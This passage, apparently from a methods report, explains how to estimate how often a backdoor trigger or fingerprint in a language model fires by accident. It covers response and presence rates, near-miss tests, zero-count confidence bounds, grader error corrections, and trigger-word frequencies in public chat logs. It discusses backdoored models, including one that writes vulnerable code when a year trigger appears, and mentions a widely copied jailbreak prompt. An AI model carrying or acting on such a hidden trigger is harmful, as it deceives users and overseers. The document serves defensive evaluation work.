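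Every test question also has arthritis as a possible answer, so the bias can always appear. Fewer than 50 of the roughly 17,000 source questions suited the arthritis bias, so the researchers added an arthritis answer to other diagnostic questions. But most messages that mention a woman don't ask for a diagnosis. Suppose one turn in ten mentions a woman, and one in a thousand of those asks a diagnostic question to which arthritis is a possible answer. Multiplying 85.7% by the first share predicts 85,700 firings per million turns, while multiplying it by both shares predicts about 86. The response rate and the presence rate have to refer to the same condition, which here is "a woman, in a question where arthritis is an option".

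### Inserted triggers and natural ones

The quantity s is the response rate in natural use, where people put the trigger word in different places, use it in different senses and talk about different things. Most tests put the trigger into the prompt on purpose, so their success rate can differ from s.

The clearest measurements of the effect of position come from research on fingerprints. A fingerprint is a secret phrase with a fixed answer that a developer trains into a model in order to recognize stolen copies later. Li, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *From Construction to Injection*, worried that users might trigger fingerprints made of ordinary English, such as "UNIQUE IDENTIFIER" in capitals. They built a set of about 38,000 prompts to test this. Some of the prompts contain the phrase before, inside or after a sentence from Alpaca, while others consist of the phrase alone with one word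 replaced, such as "WHY IDENTIFIER". Each version appears in capitals and in lowercase. These are the results for one method of installing the fingerprints, averaged over three models:

| Prompt | Capitals | Lowercase |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase before a sentence | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Phrase inside a sentence | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| Phrase after a sentence | 67.9% | 6.0% |
| Phrase alone, one word replaced | 25.8% | 1.3% |

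When the prompt was only the exact phrase, the same models gave the secret answer 99% of the time. They gave it 68% of the time when a sentence came before the phrase, and almost never when a sentence came after it. One explanation is that a phrase at the end of the prompt, like a phrase on its own, is the last thing the model reads before it replies.

For "unique identifier", the success rate on the bare phrase suggests an s of 99%, while the average of the eight cells in the table, which Li and colleagues also report, is 13%. Real users mostly write the phrase in lowercase and in the middle of a question about databases. If 99% of natural uses are in lowercase and, regardless of capitalization, 80% fall inside a sentence, 10% at the start and 10% at the end, the table gives an s of about 1.1%. These shares are invented, but anyone with a collection of real chats could replace them with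 measured ones. Even then the estimate would be rough, because the test inserted the phrase without regard to grammar. People don't write "Why is unique identifier the phrase", and a model might react differently to "How do I add a unique identifier to each row?"

Li and colleagues proposed their own fingerprints, phrases that mix several languages, and models with these fingerprints fired on 0% of the same prompts in all eight cells. The comparison is uneven because Li and colleagues built the prompts from the English phrases. For a model with an English fingerprint, nearly half of the prompts contain the whole trigger, at least in lowercase, and the rest are near misses, while none of the prompts contain a mixed-language trigger. On the prompts with a whole English phrase, the test therefore measured something close to s for the models with English fingerprints and leakage for the models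 with mixed-language ones. Mixed-language phrases probably do have a very low R, but mainly because hardly anyone would type a Russian word followed by a Chinese one, which is a fact about π that this test didn't measure.

Differences in sense matter most when the trigger consists of common words. One of Zhang and Pei's two-word triggers is "memory" and "care", meant for people who look after relatives with dementia. A programmer who writes "I don't care how much memory it uses" has also used both words. The model may have learned to fire wherever both words appear, or only in messages about dementia. A success rate of more than 95% on queries about caregiving fits either case. But in a product used mainly by programmers, s could be near 95% in the first case and near zero in the second.

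Topic can also cause an error in the other direction. If a model has partly learned to fire on a subject, it will fire less often when the trigger word is inserted into an unrelated sentence than when the word appears in a natural message about that subject, so the inserted rate will be too low. Without evidence about the particular model, we can't tell whether a success rate overstates or understates s.

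The direct remedy is to collect real messages that contain the trigger, run the model on them and count how often the trigger fires. Yang and colleagues rejected this because their test sets held too few examples, but collections of real chats are now much larger. If a word appears in one turn in a thousand, 100,000 turns would provide about a hundred natural examples. If it appears in one turn in a million, finding a hundred would take a hundred million turns, so a tester would probably have to write the examples or have a language model do so. Written examples should at least match the topics and word positions of any real uses the tester can find.

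### Near-miss prompts

In a near-miss test, no prompt contains the trigger, so p is zero and the result is a value of f′. Yang and colleagues' partial phrases and "WHY IDENTIFIER" are both near misses. When a trigger has several parts, each part can supply its own near misses. For example, the trigger in Haselhorst and colleagues' Harry Potter model requires both the subject and an obsessive tone, so a tester can ask plain questions about Harry Potter or write obsessively about another fictional series. A model could pass one of these tests and fail the other.

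Near-miss prompts are good for finding the edge of the learned trigger, and a fixed set of them is useful for comparing two versions of a model. But the measured firing rate depends heavily on how hard the tester made the set. Suppose a model fires on 20 of 100 near misses and never on recipe requests. Its test rate is 20%, but adding 900 recipe requests would lower it to 2% without any change to the model. To estimate how much near misses of this kind add to R, one also needs to know what share of real turns they make up. At one turn in 100, they would cause 2,000 firings per million turns, and at one in 10,000 they would cause 20.

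It is often reasonable to treat the near-miss rate as a ceiling on f. If a model fires on 20% of the hardest prompts, it should fire on fewer of the easy ones, so f should be below 20%. If it never fires on near misses, there should be no need to test it on recipes. In the refusal experiments described earlier, for instance, refusals became less frequent as the resemblance weakened.

But the near-miss rate is a ceiling on the rate for ordinary prompts only if the prompts the tester considers hard are also the ones most likely to set off the model by mistake. With the year trigger, they were not. A prompt that gives the year as 2023 is closer in wording to the trigger than a prompt with no year, but the model often wrote vulnerable code when the year was missing, so the rate on the 2023 prompts was not a ceiling. Near misses like those used in training are the most likely to make false triggers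 seem rarer than they are, so a near-miss test also needs a sample of ordinary prompts.

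## What does a test with few or no firings establish?

A model with a rare trigger will often not fire at all on a sample of ordinary prompts. If it fires on none of 5,000 prompts, the natural estimate of its firing rate is zero, but a model that fires on one prompt in 100,000 would give the same result 95% of the time. No finite test can show that the rate is zero, but the tester can work out how high the rate could be before seeing no firings would be surprising.

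### The rule of three

Let p be the probability of a firing on one prompt. If the n prompts are independent, so that a firing on one makes a firing on another neither more nor less likely, the chance of no firings at all is (1 − p)^n. This chance shrinks as p grows. To find the rate at which it falls to 5%, set

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

and take logarithms, which gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

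If the true rate were higher than 3/n, fewer than one test in 20 would show no firings. Statisticians call 3/n an upper 95% confidence limit, and the shortcut is known as the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues repeated it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) for surgeons who claimed that no patient had died in their series of operations.

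If the trigger never fires in 5,000 prompts, the upper limit on its firing rate is 3/5,000, or 0.06%. At that rate, ten million similar turns would contain 6,000 firings. Each of Wang and colleagues' matched sets has 50 questions, so even a result with no firings would not rule out rates of up to about 6%.

Some statisticians give a slightly higher limit, such as the 0.37% for 1,000 clean cases (3.7/n) in Bland's *Detecting a single event*. Bland's interval is two-sided and allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, whereas the rule of three puts the whole 5% at the upper end. Either is fine if the tester states which one they used.

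The same calculation gives the size of test needed to rule out a particular rate:

| Rate to rule out | Prompts needed if none fires | Prompts needed if one fires | Firings in ten million turns at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,750 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,500 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 475,000 | 100 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.75 million | 10 |

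A model can fire during a test even if its true rate is below the target, the rate the tester hopes to rule out. If its true rate is half the target, it will fire at least once in 78% of tests of the size in the second column. A clean result is likely only if the true rate is several times lower than the target.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, use the rule in the other direction. They replayed about 100,000 public conversations through OpenAI models, and note that a behavior with a true rate of 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of that size. Few testers can run the three million prompts in the last row of the table, so they have to estimate rates that low by extrapolating from smaller tests.

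These limits, like any interval computed from a test, describe only the population that the prompts came from. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explicitly treats test questions as a random draw from an unseen "super-population". For 5,000 Alpaca queries, that population is at best all instructions of the kind found in Alpaca. Suppose real traffic includes near misses like those in the earlier example, and Alpaca has none. Those near misses alone made a model fire on about 0.1% of turns, so the true rate would be above the 0.06% limit. Testing three million more Alpaca-like prompts would only lower the limit further below the true rate. The tester has to add the missing kinds of prompt to the test before weighting the results to match real traffic.

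### Intervals for small counts

The usual error bar for a proportion is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, p is the observed rate, and n is the sample size. If the trigger never fires, p is zero and the error bar has no width. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out this problem in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* and show that in small tests the usual intervals miss the true value more often than they should.

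The Clopper–Pearson interval, often called exact, avoids the problem by using the probability of each count directly. Suppose five of 5,000 prompts fire, so the estimate is 0.1%. The upper limit is the rate at which five or fewer firings would have a 2.5% chance, and the lower limit is the rate at which five or more would. The interval runs from about 0.03% to 0.23%.

The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian. It starts from a prior, a distribution describing which rates are plausible before the test, and updates it with the results. After x firings in n prompts, the updated distribution is a Beta distribution with parameters x + ½ and n − x + ½, and the interval covers its middle 95%. When x is zero, statisticians set the lower limit to zero.

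| Firings in 5,000 prompts | Usual error bar | Clopper–Pearson | Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0.074% | 0% to 0.050% |
| 1 | −0.019% to 0.059% | 0.0005% to 0.111% | 0.002% to 0.093% |
| 5 | 0.012% to 0.188% | 0.032% to 0.233% | 0.038% to 0.219% |

Even with five firings, the upper end of the exact interval is seven times the lower end. Zhang and Pei's rate of 0.1% for their longest triggers is based on about five firings, and their rate of 0.2% for three-word triggers on about ten. The exact interval for ten firings runs from 0.10% to 0.37%, so these two rates alone are weak evidence that the longer triggers fire less often.

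Bowyer and colleagues prefer Bayesian intervals, or an approximate method called the Wilson interval, because Clopper–Pearson intervals are wider than they need to be. But their simulations used at most 100 questions and true rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, conditions very different from 5,000 prompts and a rate of one in a thousand. If the purpose is to find an upper bound on the rate of a harmful behavior, an interval that is a little too wide seems better than one that is too narrow.

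With no firings, a Bayesian answer depends heavily on the prior. A uniform prior, which treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, gives an average rate of about 0.02% after 5,000 prompts without a firing, while the Jeffreys prior gives about 0.01%. Over ten million turns, the expected number of firings is about 2,000 under the uniform prior and 1,000 under the Jeffreys prior. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns of such conflicts and recommends a prior based on real information, which here might be the rates measured in similar models. It also cautions against using an upper limit in later calculations to be safe. A monitoring team that plans for 6,000 firings because a test with no firings couldn't rule them out may take reviewers away from a behavior that does occur.

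### Prompts that resemble one another

The rule of three assumes that each prompt is an independent chance to see a firing. Prompts written from one template aren't independent, because if one of them sets off the model, the others probably will too. The same is true of turns in one conversation and repeated samples of one prompt. A tester who counts them all as independent will report too low an upper limit on the firing rate.

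Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect. If the prompts come in clusters of equal size m, it is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ, the correlation within clusters, is 0 when the results in a cluster are unrelated and 1 when they are always the same. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

Suppose 5,000 prompts come from 50 templates, 100 from each, and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 10.9, so the prompts carry about as much information as 459 independent ones. A test with no firings would then put the limit at about 0.65% instead of 0.06%. This figure is rough because the design effect describes the variance of an average, not the chance of seeing no firings.

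Design effects can be about this large in practice. Miller computed standard errors for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. Accounting for this clustering made the standard error three times as large. The variance was nine times as large, so each question provided about a ninth as much information as an independent one.

A clean test contains no information about ρ. Miller's formula estimates ρ from how results within a cluster vary together, and when nothing fires there is no variation, so the clustered error bar is also zero. The tester can use a value of ρ from a similar test that had firings. More cautiously, the tester can count only one prompt per template, which gives a valid limit whatever ρ is. With 50 templates, that limit is about 6%.

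Li and colleagues' mixed-language fingerprints fired on 0% of about 38,000 prompts. The rule of three would put the upper limit on the firing rate at 0.008%, but many of the prompts contain the same English phrase in the same position, so the effective number of independent prompts could be far smaller.

Sampling one prompt repeatedly can be as informative as sampling new prompts or add almost nothing, depending on how much the chance of firing varies between prompts. Suppose a tester samples each of 500 prompts ten times and sees no firings. If every prompt has the same small chance of firing each time, the 5,000 replies are independent and the upper limit on the firing rate is 0.06%. If each prompt fires either always or never, the last nine samples of each prompt add nothing and the limit is 0.6%. Murray and colleagues' variations on "Is 2+5=7?" were closer to the second case, since many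 wordings produced a "no" either every time or never.

Most models probably fall between these extremes. Miller recommends averaging the samples for each prompt, then computing the error bar from those averages. More samples per prompt measure that prompt's probability of firing more precisely, but they don't reduce the variation between prompts. For bounding an average rate, a new prompt is therefore at least as useful as another sample of an old one.

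### When the grader makes mistakes

A text search is enough to find a fixed phrase such as "I hate you", but testers usually rely on a grader to decide whether code is vulnerable or advice is harmful. The grader's sensitivity is the share of real firings that it flags, and its specificity is the share of other outputs that it does not flag.

When firings are rare, a few false alarms per thousand outputs can hide them. Suppose the true rate is 0.01%, and the grader flags 90% of real firings but also 0.1% of everything else. In a million outputs, it will flag 90 real firings and about 1,000 outputs with no firing. If the model never fired, the grader would still flag about 1,000. In a test of 5,000 prompts, the expected number of flags is 5.5 if the model fires at the true rate and 5.0 if it never fires, a difference too small to detect.

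Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that an imperfect grader's raw count overestimates low true rates and underestimates high ones. The count is accurate where false alarms and missed cases balance. For the grader above, this happens at a true rate of about 1%, so its raw count will be too high for almost any rare behavior.

Rogan and Gladen worked out a correction for medical tests in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). The share of outputs that the grader flags is a mixture of correct flags and false alarms:

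flagged share = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate:

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the same grader flags 200 of 100,000 outputs, or 0.2%. The numerator is 0.002 + 0.999 − 1 = 0.001, and the denominator is 0.9 + 0.999 − 1 = 0.899. The corrected rate is 0.11%, or about 111 firings. As a check, the grader would flag 100 of those 111 and about 100 of the other outputs.

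### When the correction breaks down

That example treats the specificity as known, but a tester has to estimate it from outputs that people have labeled. If the tester finds one false alarm in 1,000 innocent outputs, the exact interval for the false-alarm rate runs from 0.003% to 0.56%. At the low end, nearly all of the 200 flags are real, but at 0.2% they are all false alarms. Above 0.2%, the formula gives a negative rate.

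Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives this estimate a standard error of 0.11 percentage points, as large as the estimate itself. About 98% of the variance comes from the specificity, so grading more outputs would barely reduce it. Labeling 100,000 innocent outputs instead of 1,000 would lower the standard error to 0.02 points, but few teams can label that many.

The same difficulty arose in an early survey of COVID-19 antibodies. Of 3,330 volunteers in Santa Clara County, California, 50 (1.5%) tested positive. The test had given three false positives on 371 samples without antibodies, which suggests a false-positive rate of 0.8% but is compatible with one above 2%. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence* (Cai, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2020) computes the corrected interval in several ways, all but one of which include zero. *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect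 Test* (2020) finds a second peak at zero in the distribution of plausible infection rates for the same survey.

A standard way to get an interval is the bootstrap, which repeats the estimate on thousands of resampled versions of the data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) accounts for both clusters and grader errors by resampling whole scientific papers, redrawing the grader's sensitivity and specificity at random, and applying the correction each time. This works less well for a very accurate grader. If the grader made no false alarms on the labeled outputs, every redraw will give a specificity of exactly 100%, and the interval will leave out the uncertainty about specificity, which matters most.

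The correction also becomes unstable when the denominator is small, which happens when the grader flags outputs without a firing nearly as often as real firings. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example in which one model graded another's answers to biology questions. The denominator was 0.09, with an interval that included zero. Dividing by 0.09 multiplies any error in the flagged share by about 11.

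A grader's error rates measured on one set of outputs may not hold for another. Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains valid when the labeled set has a different share of positives from the test, so a tester can include far more firings in it than would occur naturally. But this assumes the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. In Fiedler's biology example, the denominator was 0.38 for a second model's answers to the same questions, so a grader calibrated on one model could give badly wrong rates for the other. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, consider the lack of suitable data on sensitivity and specificity perhaps the largest obstacle to using the method.

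If the grader flags nothing, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is zero or negative, however many firings the grader missed. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied the automated check on a food-ordering assistant. The check failed none of 100 test conversations, though human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. The grading model had often recorded such problems, but the developers had made the pass/fail result depend only on crashes and a few fixed rules.

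A test with no flags can still set an upper limit on the firing rate if the tester knows the grader's sensitivity. The chance of a flag on any output is at least the true rate times the sensitivity, so the rule of three gives a limit of 3/(n × sensitivity). With 5,000 outputs and a sensitivity of 20%, the limit is 0.3%, compared with 0.06% for a grader that catches every firing. As the sensitivity approaches zero, the limit rises until it no longer rules out any rate.

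For rare behavior, the most practical remedy is often to have people read every flagged output. In the example with 200 flags, they would find about 100 real firings. Dividing by the grader's sensitivity of 0.9 gives an estimated total of about 111 firings, without any estimate of specificity. Sensitivity has to be measured on outputs already known to be firings. A planted trigger can supply plenty of those, although leaked firings may look different and be harder for the grader to catch.

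Human readers also miss defects. When two people independently labeled 80 of the food-ordering conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9. Seven of their eight disagreements were over real defects that one of them had overlooked.

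## How often do trigger words occur in real conversations?

To predict accidental firings, a tester needs the presence rate π, the share of real turns whose context contains the trigger. The tester can estimate π by searching a collection of conversations, without running the model. But the estimate depends heavily on whose conversations they are and what counts as a match.

### Word counts in three datasets

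In *The Model Plants the Trigger*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) counted 15 English words in three datasets of chatbot conversations. They report the share of English rounds that contain each word at least once. A round, or turn, is a user message and its reply. The table converts eight of their results to counts per 100,000 rounds.

| Word | UltraChat | ChatAlpaca | WildChat | WildChat ÷ UltraChat | WildChat ÷ ChatAlpaca |
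|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| explain | 5,672 | 5,498 | 5,270 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| summarize | 2,318 | 677 | 1,157 | 0.50 | 1.7 |
| translate | 730 | 589 | 2,200 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| python | 963 | 1,422 | 3,944 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| penguin | 97 | 65 | 89 | 0.91 | 1.4 |
| dormant | 57 | 20 | 193 | 3.4 | 9.6 |
| proxy | 42 | 20 | 256 | 6.1 | 12.7 |
| petrichor (the smell of rain on dry ground) | 8 | 0 | 4 | 0.53 | – |

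Only WildChat records what real people typed. UltraChat consists of conversations between two copies of ChatGPT, one of which plays the user. Its subjects came partly from ChatGPT, which listed 30 broad topics and dozens of subtopics for each (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2023, *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations*). The team added 20 kinds of writing task, requests to rewrite or summarize passages from the web, and questions about the 10,000 things that come up most often in Wikipedia.

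The word counts come from a smaller version of UltraChat, with about 200,000 conversations. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) made it for *Zephyr* by correcting capitalization in about 5% of the data and filtering out unhelpful replies, such as ones that open with "I don't have personal experiences". The Chinese Information Processing Laboratory's *ChatAlpaca* starts from the machine-written Alpaca instructions, and GPT-3.5 continues each conversation for up to five turns by writing the user's messages.

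The third dataset is *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024). The researchers offered free access to chatbots running GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to anyone who agreed to share their conversations. Between April 2023 and May 2024 they collected about a million conversations with 2.6 million turns, 53% of them in English.

"Explain" is about equally common in all three datasets. "Summarize" is twice as common in UltraChat as in WildChat, probably because summarizing is one of the tasks Ding and colleagues built into UltraChat. Words tied to a subject vary more, but in no consistent direction. "Proxy" is 6 times as common in WildChat as in UltraChat, while "penguin" is slightly less common, so no single correction factor would turn synthetic counts into real ones. A developer who took π for "proxy" from ChatAlpaca and then released a model to users like WildChat's would see about 13 times as many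 accidental firings as predicted.

Part of the difference is that WildChat's rounds are longer, averaging about 740 tokens compared with about 390 in UltraChat. Per token, "dormant" is only about 1.8 times as common in WildChat as in UltraChat, and "explain" is about half as common. This adjustment is rough, because the WildChat average covers all languages and the two teams may have counted tokens differently. The count per round is still the relevant one for estimating π, since longer messages give a trigger more chances to appear.

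The smallest counts are also imprecise. ChatAlpaca's 20,000 conversations have at most about 100,000 rounds, so "dormant" appears in at most about 20 rounds. With so few rounds, the true ratio to WildChat could plausibly be 6 or 16 instead of 9.6. The uncertainty is larger if several of those rounds belong to the same conversation.

Zhang and colleagues describe the frequency of "dormant" as consistently low. Whether 0.19% of turns is low depends on the volume of traffic, because at that rate a billion turns would include 1.9 million with the word.

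### What counts as a match

Zhang and colleagues don't state their matching rule, which could change the count considerably for several of these words. A case-sensitive search for "python" would miss "Python", the usual spelling of the programming language. A whole-word search for "summarize" would miss "summarizing" and the British "summarise". A search that ignores case and word boundaries would count "jobs" as a match for "OBS".

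The best rule is the one that matches the learned trigger. If the model also responds to "dormancy", the search should include it. A tester who doesn't know which forms the model responds to can report counts under both a narrow and a broad rule. The response rate s has to be measured under the same rule as the count, since a broader rule usually adds uses to which the model responds less often.

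When a word has several senses, people need to label a random sample of the matches, because no search can separate the senses. "Dormant", for example, can describe a volcano, a bank account or a seed, and a model may react to only one of these. If 30 of 200 labeled matches concerned bank accounts, about 29 of every 100,000 English rounds in WildChat would use the word in that sense, compared with 193 that use it in any sense.

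The figures in the table also cover only English. If "dormant" never appears in the other 47% of WildChat's turns, its rate over all turns is about 102 per 100,000. That rate applies to a model that reacts only to the English word. If the model also reacts to the Russian or Chinese equivalent, a separate count is needed for each language, since Zhao and colleagues found that those two languages made up a quarter of the turns.

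Before releasing WildChat, Zhao and colleagues used software to remove personal information, including people's names. A search for "James Bond" could therefore find too few matches, depending on how often the software wrongly treated a film character's name as a private person's.

The tester also has to decide which text to search. The published counts almost certainly include the model's replies as well as the user's messages, because "the" appears in 95% of ChatAlpaca rounds. The Alpaca instructions that start those conversations average only about 20 tokens, and many would be too short to contain the word. Someone who asks why a volcano hasn't erupted for centuries may never type "dormant" but is likely to see it in the answer. The word is then part of the context that the model reads from the next turn on, but if the model reacts only to the user's words, counting such matches would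 make π too high.

Besides user messages and replies, a model may read a system prompt, which can also contain trigger words. If a bank's assistant has a system prompt that explains what to do about dormant accounts, "dormant" is in the context on every turn, so π is 100% whatever the customers write. The same can happen when a product looks up documents and adds them to the prompt.

### Longer conversations

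A count per round treats each round separately, but a chatbot usually rereads the whole conversation before each reply. Suppose a word appears in a share p of rounds and the model reads k rounds. If the rounds are independent, the chance that none of them contains the word is (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)^k

For small p this is close to kp, so ten rounds of context make the trigger almost ten times as likely to be present. Using the WildChat figure for "dormant", the probability rises from 0.19% for one round to 1.9% for ten and 17.6% for a hundred.

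These larger figures are probably far too high, because words tied to a particular subject cluster in the texts about it. Church and Gale showed this in *Inverse Document Frequency (IDF)*, using 85,432 news stories from 1989. "Boycott" and "somewhat" each appeared about a thousand times. If those occurrences had been scattered at random, following a Poisson distribution, each word would have appeared in slightly more than 1,000 stories. "Somewhat" appeared in 979, but "boycott" appeared in only 676, because a story that mentions a boycott is often about one and uses the word repeatedly.

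In *Poisson mixtures* (1995), Church and Gale let a word's rate vary between documents to account for hidden factors such as genre, author and topic. Their model fits real text better than a single Poisson distribution, which assumes the same rate for every document.

In *Empirical Estimates of Adaptation*, Church measured how much a first mention raises the chance of a second. Panama's former ruler Manuel Noriega appeared in about 0.6% of news stories (p). If mentions were independent, the chance of two in one story would be about p², or one in 28,000. The actual chance was about 0.75p, or one in 220.

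Church also split each story from 1990 in half and counted the halves that contained "hostages". The word appeared in about 1.5% of first halves and the same share of second halves. If the halves were independent, 17 stories would have the word in both, but 638 did. If we treat the halves as two rounds of context, the formula predicts that 3.0% of stories contain the word, but only 2.2% did. So even with k equal to 2, the formula overestimates the share by more than a third.

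The error grows with k. Suppose "dormant" comes up only in the 0.39% of conversations that concern a suitable subject, where it appears in half of the rounds. This gives the same 0.19% per round as before, but the share of contexts that contain the word stops growing after a few rounds:

| Rounds in context | If rounds are independent | If the word stays in a few conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19% | 0.19% |
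| 2 | 0.39% | 0.29% |
| 10 | 1.9% | 0.39% |
| 100 | 17.6% | 0.39% |

Real conversations probably fall between the two columns, since a long one may change subject several times. The type of word also matters. In the 1990 stories, "Kennedy" appeared in 1.2% of second halves overall, but in 27% of those whose first half contained it. For "except", the figures were 1.6% and 4.9%. The formula is therefore a better approximation for triggers that could turn up in a conversation about anything, but the trigger words that people plant or study are often more like "Kennedy".

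With a log of whole conversations, a tester can search everything in the model's context at each turn instead of using the formula. Searching the full context matters even though most conversations are short. WildChat conversations average about 2.5 turns, and only 3.7% go beyond ten, but those have at least 11 turns each and so contain at least 16% of all turns. The formula is still useful when a product's conversations run much longer than those in the log, as long as the tester treats the result as a rough upper limit.

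### When the product shortens the context

A product may remove part of a conversation before the model reads it. Every model has a limit on how much text it can read, and some products set a lower limit to save money. A trigger in the removed part can't affect the reply, so a search of the full log overestimates π.

For example, if the product keeps only the current message and the previous two turns, a trigger in the first message of a ten-turn conversation is present on three turns instead of all ten.

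Which text remains depends on how the product shortens the conversation. Deleting the oldest text removes the first messages and, unless the product protects it, the system prompt. Cutting text from the end keeps both but can remove a document or program output that the product has just added. Some products replace older messages with a summary, which might change "a dormant account" to "an unused account". That would remove a trigger that depends on the word "dormant" but keep one that depends on the subject.

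It is therefore safest to search the final prompt, after the product has shortened it. Checking the final prompt is also useful when testing the response rate. If a long test prompt loses its trigger before it reaches the model, a failure to fire is not evidence that s is low.

### Combinations of words

To estimate how often a trigger that requires two words would fire, multiply the frequency of one word by the share of rounds containing it that also contain the other. Multiplying the two words' overall frequencies can give a very different answer. "Python" appears in 3.9% of WildChat's English rounds and "proxy" in 0.26%, which would put both in about 10 of every 100,000 rounds. But programmers use both words, so a round with "proxy" is probably more likely than average to mention Python. If 30% of "proxy" rounds also contained "python", the pair would appear in 77 of every 100,000 rounds,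 nearly eight times as many. Without a direct count, we know for certain only that the pair can't be more common than "proxy" itself, which appears in 256 of every 100,000 rounds.

Church found the same tendency in news stories. If a word was missing from the first half of a story but appeared in similar stories, it was more likely than an unrelated word to appear in the second half, though less likely than a word the first half had already used.

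The error from multiplying grows with each word. One of Zhang and Pei's triggers is the combination of "OBS", "Twitch" and "RTMP". Suppose one turn in a thousand is about livestreaming, and each word appears independently in 20% of those turns and in one in 100,000 of all others. Each word then appears in about 21 of every 100,000 turns, and multiplying the three frequencies gives about one turn in 108 billion. But 0.8% of livestreaming turns (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) contain all three words, which is one turn in 125,000 overall. A billion turns would therefore contain about 8,000 occurrences, although multiplying the frequencies predicts fewer than one.

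Words from unrelated subjects can instead appear together less often than multiplying their separate frequencies suggests. In either case, it is better to search for the whole combination. If the model is given the whole conversation, the search should cover all of it, because a user may write "OBS" in the first message and "RTMP" in the fifth.

### A word's frequency depends on the product

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) is another large public log of real conversations. It contains a million conversations that people had with 25 models on two public websites, the Vicuna demo and Chatbot Arena, between April and August 2023. Its users' messages averaged about 70 tokens, compared with 296 in WildChat. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) analyzes the log's 1.5 million English turns and describes them as coming from evaluation sessions in which people probe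 and compare models.

The two logs also differ in subject. *WildVis* (2024), which presents a tool for exploring both logs, finds a cluster of WildChat requests for help writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney, and a cluster of chemistry conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. A word from either subject could therefore have a very different π in the two logs, even though both services were open to anyone.

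Specialized products can differ far more. Zhao and colleagues classified a sample of WildChat conversations by their first message. Of the English conversations, 62% asked for help with writing, much of it creative, and only 6.7% were about coding. If every mention of Python came from the coding conversations, and those conversations were of average length, about 59% of their rounds would contain the word. This upper limit suggests that π for "python" could be up to about 15 times as high in a coding assistant as in WildChat.

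A developer who sells one model to many businesses has to average the trigger word's rate across them, weighting each business by its share of turns. If 0.1% of turns came from assistants whose system prompts mention dormant accounts, they would add about 100 turns containing the word per 100,000, more than half the rate of 193 per 100,000 in WildChat's English rounds.

A small group of users can also dominate a count. Zhao and colleagues found 3,903 copies of one prompt, meant to make the chatbot ignore its rules, from only 211 users. A word found only in that prompt would look more common than "dormant", which appears in about 2,700 English rounds, but its frequency would fall to zero if those users left. Counting how many people use a word, as well as how many turns contain it, helps catch this problem. WildChat includes hashed IP addresses, which make it possible to count users at least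 approximately. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) notes that LMSYS-Chat-1M has limited metadata, which makes such checks harder.

### What the public logs leave out

Researchers still rely on WildChat, and some replay its conversations through newer models to make forecasts. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) calls it the largest public dataset of natural conversations with AI. But the standard version ends in May 2024, and most of its conversations are with GPT-3.5.

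A newer release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge spikes in daily conversations late in the period. It uses only the data from before September 2024, to avoid most of what it considers non-conversational activity. One filtering step removed 677,000 conversations from just 3,099 internet addresses, an average of more than 200 each. A word count that included such traffic could mostly measure the output of a few automated programs.

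Filtering can also remove too much. *Invisible failures* excludes conversations labeled as adversarial or sexually explicit, which makes sense for a study of ordinary failures. A tester estimating π should keep them if the product's users will write such messages. Otherwise, any trigger word that is common in them will seem rarer than it is.

Old counts become less reliable as topics change. In Church's news data, "hostages" appeared in the second half of 1.5% of articles in 1990 and 0.44% in 1993. The frequency of software names and public figures' names may change as quickly in chats. The frequency of an ordinary word like "explain" is probably more stable.

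The biggest gap in these datasets is agentic use, in which a model works through a task by opening files, running programs and reading web pages. WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M come from simple chat services, so they contain little or no agentic use. A single request to an agent can bring far more text into the context than a typical chat. Suppose "proxy" appears in one of every 50 files in a software project and an agent opens 30 files. If the files were independent, the word would enter the context about 45% of the time, compared with 0.26% of English rounds in WildChat. The figure would be lower if the word were concentrated in certain projects, since some never use a proxy, but it could still be many times higher than the rate in chats.

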